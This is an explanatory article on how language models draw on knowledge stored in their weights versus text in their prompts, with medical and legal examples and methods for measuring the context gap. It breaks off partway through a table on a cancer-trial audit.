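# Knowledge in a language model's weights and knowledge in its prompt: finding the boundary in medicine, law and other specialised work

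## What it means for knowledge to be in the weights or in the prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a short word or a piece of a longer one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way. The content of an answer comes from the model's weights, the prompt, or both.

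The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The developer adjusts the weights during training and then leaves them fixed while people use the model. The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents and any instructions the operator has added that the user can't see.

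The prompt has to fit into the model's *context window*, which Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens to working memory. The answer takes up room there too. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is roughly 555,000 words by the conversion in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), enough for a large textbook but far too little for everything a hospital has on file.

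A model's weights contain knowledge only up to its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. That date is April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also lists a "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. The two dates can differ because people keep writing about events for years, so the training data includes only a small, early share of the text about the last few months before the knowledge cutoff.

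*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines *parametric knowledge* as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and carries in its weights. This definition gives no way to tell whether a particular fact is in the weights. Examining the model's internals doesn't settle this either. Augenstein's group removed most of the neurons in the layers they studied, which earlier researchers had credited with holding the knowledge, and the model's predictions hardly changed.

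The working definition depends on what the model does when it is asked again with the relevant text removed from the prompt. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can still produce without that text, and *in-context knowledge* is what it can use only because the text is there.

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. Standard references give 4 grams, and a model can answer that from its weights. Now suppose the pharmacy has set a limit of 3 grams on one ward, and the nurse asks for that ward's limit. With the pharmacy's policy in its prompt, the model answers 3 grams. Without the policy, it answers 4 grams or says it can't tell. The *context gap* is the drop in the model's score on a whole set of questions when such material is removed from the prompt.

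### How a fact gets into the weights

Nobody enters facts into a language model one at a time. Training consists of a single exercise, which the developer's computers repeat over an enormous body of text. The model sees the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The program compares these with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = − Σ log P(token *i* | all the tokens before it)

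If the passage reads "the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is 4 grams" and the model gave "4" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90%, it would have added 0.1. The program then shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. *Facts in Stats* (2025) starts from the observation that nothing in the data marks such a sentence as a fact, so the same process has to teach both grammar and pharmacology.

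A single exposure to a fact in training teaches a model little. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues slipped invented facts into the training text at intervals. The model learned a little at each exposure and lost some of it in between. Repetition is therefore necessary, but repeating one sentence mostly teaches the model the wording rather than the fact. The same paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on made-up biographies and raised the share of facts memorised from 9.7% to 96.6% by adding paraphrases. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar comparison. Models that had seen the same statement repeatedly could often answer a new question about it approximately correctly, but under strict marking they scored lower than models that had seen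 restatements, question-and-answer pairs and consequences of the fact.

Biographies are easy material, and Lee and colleagues wanted something closer to professional knowledge. They chose twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports, all published after the training cutoff of the open model OLMo-2. They had another model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum answers. Then they continued OLMo-2's training, keeping the amount of relevant text equal across conditions.

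In the run closest to ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts before training on any of the documents. Training repeatedly on the original documents raised the score to 37.2%, while training only on the rewritten versions raised it to 42.3%. On questions that required combining facts, the score rose from 41.3% to 42.1% with the originals and to 50.9% with the rewritten versions.

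These gains are small for the effort involved. The model that had seen only the rewritten versions was also worse than the others at predicting the exact words of the source, which is a drawback for lawyers. A model seems to learn a judgment's content from discussion of it in many places, but its exact wording only from repeated exposure to the judgment itself.

### Rare facts

Most specialist knowledge appears in few places. It is usually called *long-tail knowledge*, after the shape of a frequency chart in which a few facts appear constantly and most hardly ever do.

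*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a quiz question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. It also found evidence that this relation was causal. It estimated that models of that time would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

Training explains much of this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains that a fact's expected effect on the weights during training is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A rare fact seldom affects the weights, and between its occurrences the rest of the corpus shifts the same weights in other directions. When the true answer is rare, a model can also lower its loss without learning it, by predicting whatever is typical for the category.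 Asked for the dose of an obscure antidote, the model may well give a fluent answer with a dose that would be normal for a more common drug.

A model's weights also have limited space. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across such studies. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3 would hold between 44 and 88 gigabytes, but this is a long extrapolation, since the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines model size and frequency in a single formula for predicting factual recall.

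The largest models now seem to hold even rare facts in their weights, at least those found on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. To see whether the weights held a fact, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and let the model complete it. To see whether the model could use the fact, they asked four plain questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

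GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer at once, they were unreliable on a quarter to a third of them. Rarity reduced recall much more than completion. Gemini 3 Pro completed 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it could complete, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. When allowed to reason before answering ("thinking"), models designed to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly.

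A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent from the model's weights. But Calderon and colleagues tested facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other text. For facts with no Wikipedia page, such as a county court's filing rules, the older explanation that the model's weights simply don't contain them probably still holds.

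### Reading a fact from the prompt

Pasting a document into the prompt does not change the model's weights. The model uses the document through *attention*, a mechanism in each layer that consists of multiple *attention heads*. At every position in the text, a head compares that position with all the earlier ones, divides a fixed total of attention among them, and carries information forward from each in proportion to its share. Most heads attend to nearby words. When the next token of the answer already appears in the prompt, a few heads put most of their attention there, and the model repeats the token in its answer.

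*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) gave these heads their name. Every model in that study that could handle long prompts had a small set of them, and later training reused the set that pretraining had produced. They make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). The evidence that they retrieve information from the prompt is that switching them off sharply reduces factual accuracy on long prompts, while switching off other heads does not. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes them from *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that has occurred before (after "A B … A", predict "B"). A retrieval head can fetch a passage from far back in the prompt because the passage answers the question, even if the wording doesn't repeat.

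Understanding the prompt still depends on knowledge in the weights. A model that had never learned that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug would have trouble using an American policy on acetaminophen to answer a British question about paracetamol.

Somebody has to put the right text into the prompt, and with a large archive nobody can do it by hand. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) automates the job in three stages:

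1. **Retrieval.** A search system compares the question with a collection of documents and returns the passages that match best.
2. **Augmentation.** The software joins those passages to the question to make one longer prompt.
3. **Generation.** The model answers with the passages in its context window.

The term RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which trained a model together with its document store and showed that swapping the store could update the model's knowledge. Simpler versions also work. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used an off-the-shelf search system to find Wikipedia passages, pasted them in front of the question, and got significantly better answers from the smaller models. RAG supplies ordinary in-context knowledge, which is only as good as the search. If the search returns another ward's policy, the model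 can copy the wrong number from it as easily as it would copy the right number from the correct policy.

### What kind of training text produces both abilities

Language models learn to use documents in their prompts during ordinary pretraining, even though it isn't designed to teach this. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties of the training text that produce this ability. They trained small, eight-layer models from scratch on the biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. The wording of the training paragraphs, test documents and test questions never overlapped, so a model could not rely on memorised strings.

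Throughout training, they tested whether the model could answer questions about a person from the training data with no document in the prompt. They also tested whether it could answer questions about a person it had never seen, given a paragraph about that person and two distractor paragraphs. Finally, they put a false value in the prompt for a person from the training data and recorded which value the model gave.

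The first experiments varied repetition. When each person appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts from its weights but never learned to use the prompt. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs on each of three people, in shuffled order, the model learned to do both, starting with using the prompt. Repetition helps because the model can only use its weights to predict the first mention of a birth city, but can use the earlier text to predict the second. However, when the prompt conflicted with the weights, these models nearly always followed the prompt, even about people whose details they had learned almost perfectly.

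Real text contains mistakes, so Kim and colleagues next replaced some of the values in the leading paragraph with random ones. Replacing 1% was enough to make the model's answers begin to follow its weights once it had learned a person's details well. This solved one problem, but the model also got worse at using the prompt for people it had never seen, about whom its weights held no information.

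A skewed distribution, in which a few people appear very often and most appear rarely, largely fixed this (the person at rank *r* appears in proportion to 1/*r*). The table shows accuracy on unseen people at the end of training, with the answer in the prompt.

| Values altered | All people equally frequent | A few frequent, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

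With both the skew and 1% of errors, the models also handled conflicts between the weights and the prompt sensibly. Their answers came to follow the weights for the most frequent people but kept following the prompt for the rarest. The skew alone did not produce this. The long tail makes specialist facts hard to recall, but it also maintains a model's ability to read them from a document. A developer who removes all duplicates and errors from the training text and evens out its topics may damage that ability.

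Kim and colleagues tested whether this carries over to real models by checking saved training stages of two open ones, Pythia and Olmo, on countries and their capitals. Again, the models learned to use the prompt before they learned to recall the facts. When the prompt and the weights conflicted, the models' answers shifted over training from the prompt towards the weights. This evidence is correlational, and capitals are far from the long tail of rarely mentioned facts. Later training can reverse the shift. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the share of conflicts in which Pythia's answer matched its weights fell from 87% to 18%.

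The same study shows roughly where the two routes part. At the last token of the question, attention to the person's name goes with recall from the weights, and attention to the value in the document goes with use of the prompt. Put the paracetamol question in that form. With no policy attached, the heads draw on the word "paracetamol", which training has tied to painkillers, to the liver and to 4 grams, and "4" gets most of the probability. With the policy attached, the same weights run over a longer text. Retrieval heads find the line about the ward's maximum and raise the probability of "3". The association with 4 grams is still there and still counts for something, and this is what makes a *knowledge conflict*, a case where prompt and training disagree, hard to predict from the prompt alone. (Real models spread this work over many layers, so the sketch is a simplification.)

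### Different kinds of specialist knowledge

Whether a piece of professional knowledge is likely to be in the weights or in the prompt depends on who has written it down, how often, and when. *Public facts*, such as that insulin lowers blood sugar, appear in thousands of texts in many different wordings, so a large model nearly always has them in its weights.

*Conventions* are choices a group has made that could have been different. For example, one software team writes `patient_id` and another writes `patientId`. Both styles are common in a model's training data, but the model can't work out by reasoning which one a particular team chose. Unless the prompt specifies the style, the model will probably use the more common one, which will look competent but may be wrong for that team.

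*Local or recent facts*, such as a filing deadline that a court changed last month, are missing from the weights because the text containing them was private or did not yet exist during training. Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, point to the measurements, procedures and safety information that organisations keep in confidential reports and datasheets. Facts that change over time also cause what Augenstein calls intra-memory conflict, where the training text contains both the old and new values and the weights may carry traces of both.

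*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down anywhere a model can read. For example, a triage nurse may send a patient straight through because something about the breathing looks wrong, without being able to explain fully what it is. Badhe and colleagues count diagnostic workflows and legal procedures as sparsely documented knowledge. Neither training nor retrieval (RAG) can supply knowledge that nobody has documented at all, so someone has to get the expert to write it down first, and some of it may be lost in the process.

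*Inferable knowledge* complicates the removal test. Suppose a new drug comes out after a model's cutoff and its name ends in "-pril". If the prompt contains only the question of what the drug is for, the model may well answer that it treats high blood pressure. This counts as parametric knowledge under the test, but the weights contain no facts about this drug, only the rule that "-pril" marks a family of blood-pressure medicines called ACE inhibitors. The model infers the answer by applying that rule to the name in the question.

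Calderon and colleagues call such cases "inference without encoding", and they switched thinking off in their completion test to exclude inference. With thinking on, models designed for it reached the right answer for at most a fifth of the facts they had failed both to complete and to answer directly. Some of those facts may have been encoded but missed by the completion test. Calderon and colleagues regard inference as less reliable than recall and warn that relying on it may encourage invented answers. The drug example shows why, since the ending of a drug's name identifies its family but not its dose. Ramipril and captopril share an ending, but their usual daily doses differ by a factor of about ten.

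## Measuring what the model knows and what the text adds

Removing a document from the prompt and asking again shows whether one answer depended on it. To learn what a model knows about a whole subject, a tester does the same with a set of questions. Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to know how well a model can answer questions about the hospital's antibiotic policy:

1. The pharmacist writes questions that each have one checkable answer, and notes which passage of the policy contains it.
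2. The model answers every question *closed-book*, with nothing else in the prompt.
3. It answers them again *open-book*, with the correct passage in the prompt. Researchers call this the "oracle" condition, since no real search system finds the correct passage every time.
4. It answers them once more with whatever passages the hospital's own search system retrieves.
5. The pharmacist compares the answers question by question.

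The model, its settings, the wording of the questions and the marking have to stay the same, or the comparison will also measure the effects of changing them.

Leaving out a run makes the others hard to interpret. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives some small examples. Two systems both score 60% with retrieved passages, but one scores 10% closed-book and the other 50%, so the passages are worth 50 points in one case and only 10 in the other. Or two systems both gain 30 points from retrieval, but the correct passages would have brought one of them 40 points and the other 80. Xia therefore computes how much of the possible gain a system recovers:

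share recovered = (score with retrieved text − closed-book score) / (score with correct passage − closed-book score)

A gain of 30 points is 75% of a possible 40 but only 37.5% of a possible 80. This percentage is meaningless if the correct passage doesn't raise the score. It can exceed 100% if the passage the tester marked as correct lacks a neighbouring sentence that would have helped.

The gap between the runs can be large. *CORTEX* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining two documents. GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% of them closed-book and 96.1% with both documents in the prompt. When the models had to search a pool of 6,000 candidates themselves, a single search raised their scores by 0.3 to 37.6 points.

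The open-book score also depends on which correct passage the tester picks. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training data is public. They scored higher with passages that came with the test questions than with passages from the training data that also contained the answer. The paper compares the training passages to a textbook and the test's own passages to an answer booklet. The pharmacist should therefore use real pages of the policy, since a summary written for the test would inflate the model's score.

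### The context gap

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, a paper on training the contents of a prompt into the weights (and unrelated to the CORTEX above), define the *context gap* as

context gap = Perf(M, Q, C) − Perf(M, Q)

Here Perf is the average score of model M on the questions Q, with or without the text C in the prompt. A clearly positive gap means the model can use the information but doesn't produce it unaided, which Zhang and colleagues call a memory failure. If the model does badly without the text and the gap is near zero, it also does badly with the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be a capability failure, where the model can't do the task even when the prompt contains the facts.

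A gap near zero can also mean that the model knew the answers all along. The gap is therefore of little use without the closed-book score beside it, and it's better still to sort the individual questions:

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | Known already | Harmed by the text |
| **Wrong closed-book** | Supplied by the text | Not usable even with the text |

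If answers are marked only as right or wrong, the context gap equals the share of questions in the "supplied" cell minus the share in the "harmed" cell. The gap could therefore be zero because the text changed no results, or because it corrected a fifth of the answers and made another fifth wrong.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) provides the numbers to fill in this table for four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 18.5% of a set of general-knowledge questions. When given a passage containing the answer, it correctly answered only 58.4% of the questions it had previously got right and 14.6% of those it had missed. As shares of all questions, 10.8% were already known, 7.7% harmed, 11.9% supplied and 69.6% not usable, for a context gap of 4.2 points. With passages from an ordinary search system, 6.5% were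 supplied and 9.5% harmed, so retrieval lowered the model's overall accuracy.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and accepting longer or partial answers would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. A passage counted as "correct" if it contained the answer as a string of characters, so it could qualify by mentioning the right year without saying what happened in it. Half of the questions came from a set that requires combining several facts, and one passage may not contain them all. The questions that the model "knew" had a closed-book score of 100% by definition, so any variation in its answers could only count as harm. Larger models are much better at using the evidence in the prompt, and most of those in *CORTEX* scored above 80% with it. But a tester who looks only for improvements would miss the harm in a model of any size.

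A model's closed-book rank also doesn't reliably predict its open-book rank. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists of facts, Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite closed-book but above both when given the source page. A hospital that will always include its policy in the prompt should choose a model by its open-book score.

### Known facts and invented facts

If the context gap measures missing knowledge, it should be near zero for facts that were in the training data and large for facts that weren't. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this with clinical questions in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They were following up a comparison in *Nature Medicine*, in which general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools that use retrieval, by asking whether a *knowledge graph* would help where documents had not.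 A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". They used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes.

The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Four OpenAI models answered 150 to 200 of them under three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, software found the graph entries most similar to the question and put these and their immediate neighbours into the prompt. In the third, a separate GPT-4.1 agent picked out the drugs and diseases in the question, wrote database queries about them, and rewrote a query up to twice if it failed or returned nothing. All four models received the same query results, so a weak model didn't have to write its own queries.

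Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then built a second graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They tested the same agent on multiple-choice questions about this graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MedQA, no help | MedQA, similar entries | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no help | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
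| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

MedQA scores changed by at most 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. On the four-option questions about invented facts, every model's score rose from chance level to nearly perfect. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru repeated the invented-facts test with three randomly generated graphs, and the average gain was 76.6 points, give or take 2.9.

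They conclude that the graph helps only when it contains something the model lacks, and that the models had already learned what is in PrimeKG. The invented facts support the first claim well, but the MedQA result is weaker evidence for the second. The agent's queries returned something 82% of the time, but a correct result may not settle the question. An exam question that describes a patient may require weighing several findings, and a list of which drugs treat which diseases doesn't show how to weigh them. GPT-4.1 nano missed 28.7% of the questions on its own, so it had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps it knew the facts in the graph and reasoned badly, or perhaps the graph didn't contain the facts it needed. A run with passages known to contain the answer would have distinguished these explanations, but the study didn't include one for MedQA.

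Their mixed benchmark is a cleaner comparison because only the novelty of the facts varies. It combines 24 textbook disease-drug pairs and 80 invented facts in one graph. All four models scored 100% on the textbook pairs, with and without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. However, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose the textbook pairs because the models reliably recalled them, so the graph could not raise those scores. The benchmark leaves out facts that a model recalls only some of the time.

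All of these invented questions are lookups. A short program with no language model also scored 100% on both halves of the mixed benchmark by finding the entry and matching it to an option. The study therefore shows that models can copy a new fact out of the prompt, but it provides little evidence about whether they can use one in a clinical judgment.

It also doesn't show that the fact has to come from a graph. In another test, with 40 invented facts and 80 questions, pasting in the source text raised accuracy from 20% to 100%, exactly as the graph did. The graph needed fewer model calls, with one to extract each of the 40 facts, while the pasted text needed one for each of the 80 questions. The comparison matters because both authors have email addresses at Samyama, which makes the graph engine they used. To their credit, they lead with a result on public data that doesn't promote the engine.

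### New drugs with informative names

Invented facts are a clean test, but hospitals care about real ones. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Each question asked which drug treats a given condition, and the wrong options were other recent drugs. With no help, the models were right about 84% of the time.

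According to the paper, the models worked out most of the answers from the drugs' names. Several names contained a part, like "-pril", that hints at the drug's use: "-drostat" pointed to high blood pressure, "-penem" to a urinary tract infection, and "-trelvir" to COVID. A drug with "copper" in its name was the obvious choice for Menkes disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. Pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, has a name that gives no clue to the cancer, and the models got it right once in twelve attempts. The paper therefore extends its rule: supplying a fact helps to the extent that the model neither learned it nor can infer it.

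But drug names can't be the whole explanation. The models chose tividenofusp alfa for Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, and the disease is hard to guess from its name. A drug approved in 2026 has usually been in clinical trials for years, with papers and press releases that name both the drug and the disease. The models may have learned the connection from these in training, so a drug's approval date is a poor guide to whether the training data covered it.

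A tester could check whether a model remembers a drug or infers its effect from its name by making up a drug name with a real ending. If the model predicts that a nonexistent "-drostat" lowers blood pressure, it is inferring this from the ending, but if it recognises only the real drug, it is remembering that drug.

### Ruling out other explanations

Guessing is the simplest way to get a right answer without knowledge. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest among *m* options, its expected score is

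score = k + (1 − k)/m

A score of 40% on four-option questions would thus mean that it knows only 20% of the answers.

However, models often beat chance when they see the options without the question, because the options contain clues. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list with a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut that has nothing to do with the subject. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other items are hard to recycle, and answer that question properly. BenchMarker tells these cases apart by having the model write the question it infers from the options and comparing that with the real one. For the pharmacist, a run with the options alone takes little effort and shows how far above 25% the model can score without the question.

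Taking the options away is a stricter control. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, about 24 points, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. The exam format evidently measures, in part, the ability to recognise an answer. But part of the drop is artificial, because some of the questions make no sense without their options. For example, one asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which has many correct answers when no options are given.

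Test questions can also leak into the training data, because developers train models on text from the web, where the well-known question sets appear with their answers. This *contamination* raises the closed-book score and shrinks the context gap, so a tester may credit a model with a general knowledge of cardiology when it has only seen the cardiology questions in training.

Contamination is difficult to prove, because most developers don't publish their training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and had them reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus managed this for 26.8% of the questions, and models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct (88.4% against 81.0%). The reconstructions themselves show little sign of leakage, despite these figures. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 120 of the successful ones and judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and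 ordinary textbook knowledge. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The models also had to complete questions from their first halves. Telling them which question set a question came from hardly helped, and only 10 of 2,160 completions came close to the original wording.

This is fairly good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the wording. It doesn't rule out leakage, since a model can learn an answer from a page without being able to recite the page. Models do memorise some of the wording when they are trained further on the question sets themselves. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), models trained this way could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options that the researchers had removed.

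Questions written after the model's knowledge cutoff avoid the problem, and so do invented facts, as long as the invented names don't have endings that give clues. An invented set is safe only until someone publishes it, so it is better to save the program that generates it and make a new set for each test.

Some question sets are now too easy to show what documents add. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.92 and 0.99 on MedQA for four recent systems. At 0.99, even a perfect document can add only one percentage point, so a context gap of zero doesn't show whether documents are useful. The same systems scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on MedXpertQA, a harder set, which leaves room for documents to make a measurable difference.

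The answer key can be wrong too. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys for those questions and judged 65 of them to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A tester who trusted those keys would classify the questions as "not usable even with the text".

Finally, a test needs enough questions. In a pilot with 8 questions, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru saw the graph raise the weakest model's score by 25 points, or two answers, and lower the strongest model's by 12.5 points, or one answer. This pattern disappeared when they used 200 questions.

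The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change when the text is added. If the text fixes *b* answers out of *n* and spoils *c*, the context gap is (b − c)/n, and when b and c are similar its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. If the text fixes 8 answers out of 200 and spoils 4, the gap is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could easily be chance. If it fixes 60 and spoils 4, the gap is 28 points, which is far too large to be chance.

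### When most questions don't need the text

Even a gap that passes all these checks is an average over questions of different kinds. Let π be the share of questions that really depend on the supplied text, γ1 the average gain on those questions, and γ0 the average gain on the rest. Then

average gain = π·γ1 + (1 − π)·γ0

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text can change the answer to a question that doesn't need it, so γ0 can be far from zero. The data are ten people's conversations with an AI companion over periods of up to four months. In a random sample of 1,169 of the users' messages, only 40 (3.4%) called for something from outside the current thread. Behnam and colleagues generated replies with only the last three messages in the prompt, and again with the messages that their annotation recorded as necessary. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2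 for how well it matched a reference reply.

Supplying the recorded messages raised the average score by 0.108, but 96% of that gain came from messages that didn't need memory. The score rose by 0.125 on messages that needed memory and by 0.107 on those that didn't. Weighted by their shares, the two groups contributed 0.004 and 0.104 to the average gain. The average gain is therefore weaker evidence that long-term memory helps than it would normally be.

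The models benefited from seeing more of the current conversation. Three messages are often too few to follow it, and the recorded messages included other recent ones that a good reply would draw on. The two prompts also labelled the messages differently, which may have had some effect. Old messages did help when they were needed, with a gain of 0.455 on 167 items whose reference reply used them. The researchers had specifically searched for many of these items.

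The 96% figure for companion chats won't carry over to medicine or law, but the algebra will. Suppose that 5% of the questions to a hospital's assistant depend on local policy, and that supplying the policy raises accuracy on these by 70 points, but the extra pages distract the model and lower its accuracy on everything else by 4 points. The average change is 0.05 × 70 − 0.95 × 4 = −0.3 points. A hospital that went by the average would switch retrieval off, and the assistant would then get the local questions wrong.

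The average alone can't show this, because many combinations of π, γ1 and γ0 produce the same total. The tester has to mark in advance which questions need the text and report the two gains separately. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru do this with their mixed benchmark, where γ0 is zero and γ1 is between 68 and 78 points. An average over that whole benchmark would mainly reflect how many invented questions it contains. To estimate π for a hospital, the pharmacist needs a random sample of the questions its staff ask.

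### Five kinds of knowing

So far, we have counted each question as known or unknown based on one answer. But a model's answer can change when the question is rephrased, or even when it is repeated word for word. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore collect 100 answers to each question, spread over 20 paraphrases, and sort the distribution of answers into five statuses. The made-up counts below illustrate the statuses for a question with three options, of which A is correct.

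| Status | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Conflicting correct | 46 | 45 | 9 |
| Absent | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Conflicting wrong | 8 | 47 | 45 |
| Consistent wrong | 10 | 82 | 8 |

With only one answer from the model, the first two rows would probably look alike, and so would the last three. An overall measure of uncertainty doesn't solve this. Entropy, the most common such measure, is about 1.37 bits both for a model that splits its answers 45/45/10 and for one that splits them 60/20/20, although only the first has two equally likely leading answers.

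KScope assigns the status with a series of statistical tests. If most replies were refusals or answers outside the options, it counts the knowledge as absent. Otherwise it tests whether the answers differ from an even spread, and if they don't, it also counts the knowledge as absent. If some options stand out, it narrows them to the leading two and tests whether one clearly beats the other. It classes the knowledge as consistent if one does and conflicting if neither does.

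Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and four question sets, two of them medical. Without any text, the models gave consistent answers, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. Adding a text that supported the correct answer increased the share of questions answered consistently and correctly for every model on every set. The increase was smallest on Hemonc, which compares cancer treatments. In some cases the text also led a model to guess, as with the smallest Qwen model on questions about medical research, probably because the texts were long.

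The statuses are useful because they call for different remedies. When knowledge is absent, the text has to supply the fact. When the model is consistently wrong, the text has to override the answer the model would otherwise give. Shortening the text helped with the other four statuses but not with this one, where adding the source's title and publication details did help. A plain closed-book score would mark both models wrong without distinguishing between them.

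Testing 500 questions with and without the text takes 100,000 answers, so a hospital might reserve the method for questions where a mistake would be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues tested it only on questions with three options and with texts that always supported the right answer, and their models are now old. By these tests, a model has "consistent" correct knowledge even if it gives the right answer only 60 times out of 100 and splits the rest evenly between two wrong ones. A nurse who asks that model once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

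## Testing which source the model follows, and changing it

A context gap shows that a text raised a model's score, but not where the model got its answers to questions it would have answered correctly without the text. Suppose a model reads the abstract of a well-known cancer trial and correctly reports that the drug worked. It may have taken this from the abstract, or recognised the trial and remembered the result. The difference matters when the text contradicts what the model learned.

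One way to test which source a model follows is to remove content from the text in its prompt step by step and measure how far accuracy falls. If the model still gives the right answer from the title alone, its weights could have supplied it. But this shows what the model can do without the text, which may differ from what it does with the text in its prompt. In the *counterfactual test*, the tester therefore keeps the text, changes one fact in it and asks again. If the answer changes with the text, the model was using the text.

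### An audit of 250 cancer trials

Windisch and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, ran both tests on 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Each trial compared two groups and had a single primary endpoint, the main outcome by which a trial is judged. The models had to say in one word whether each trial had met its primary endpoint. Of the 250 trials, 146 had met it, so always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

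The researchers gave each model five versions of every trial. One version contained only the title, and another only the DOI, a string that identifies a publication. For the counterfactual versions, they reversed the reported result with as few edits as possible. They had to change the results and conclusions of every abstract, but only 13 titles. The table gives accuracy. In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the altered abstract.

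| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
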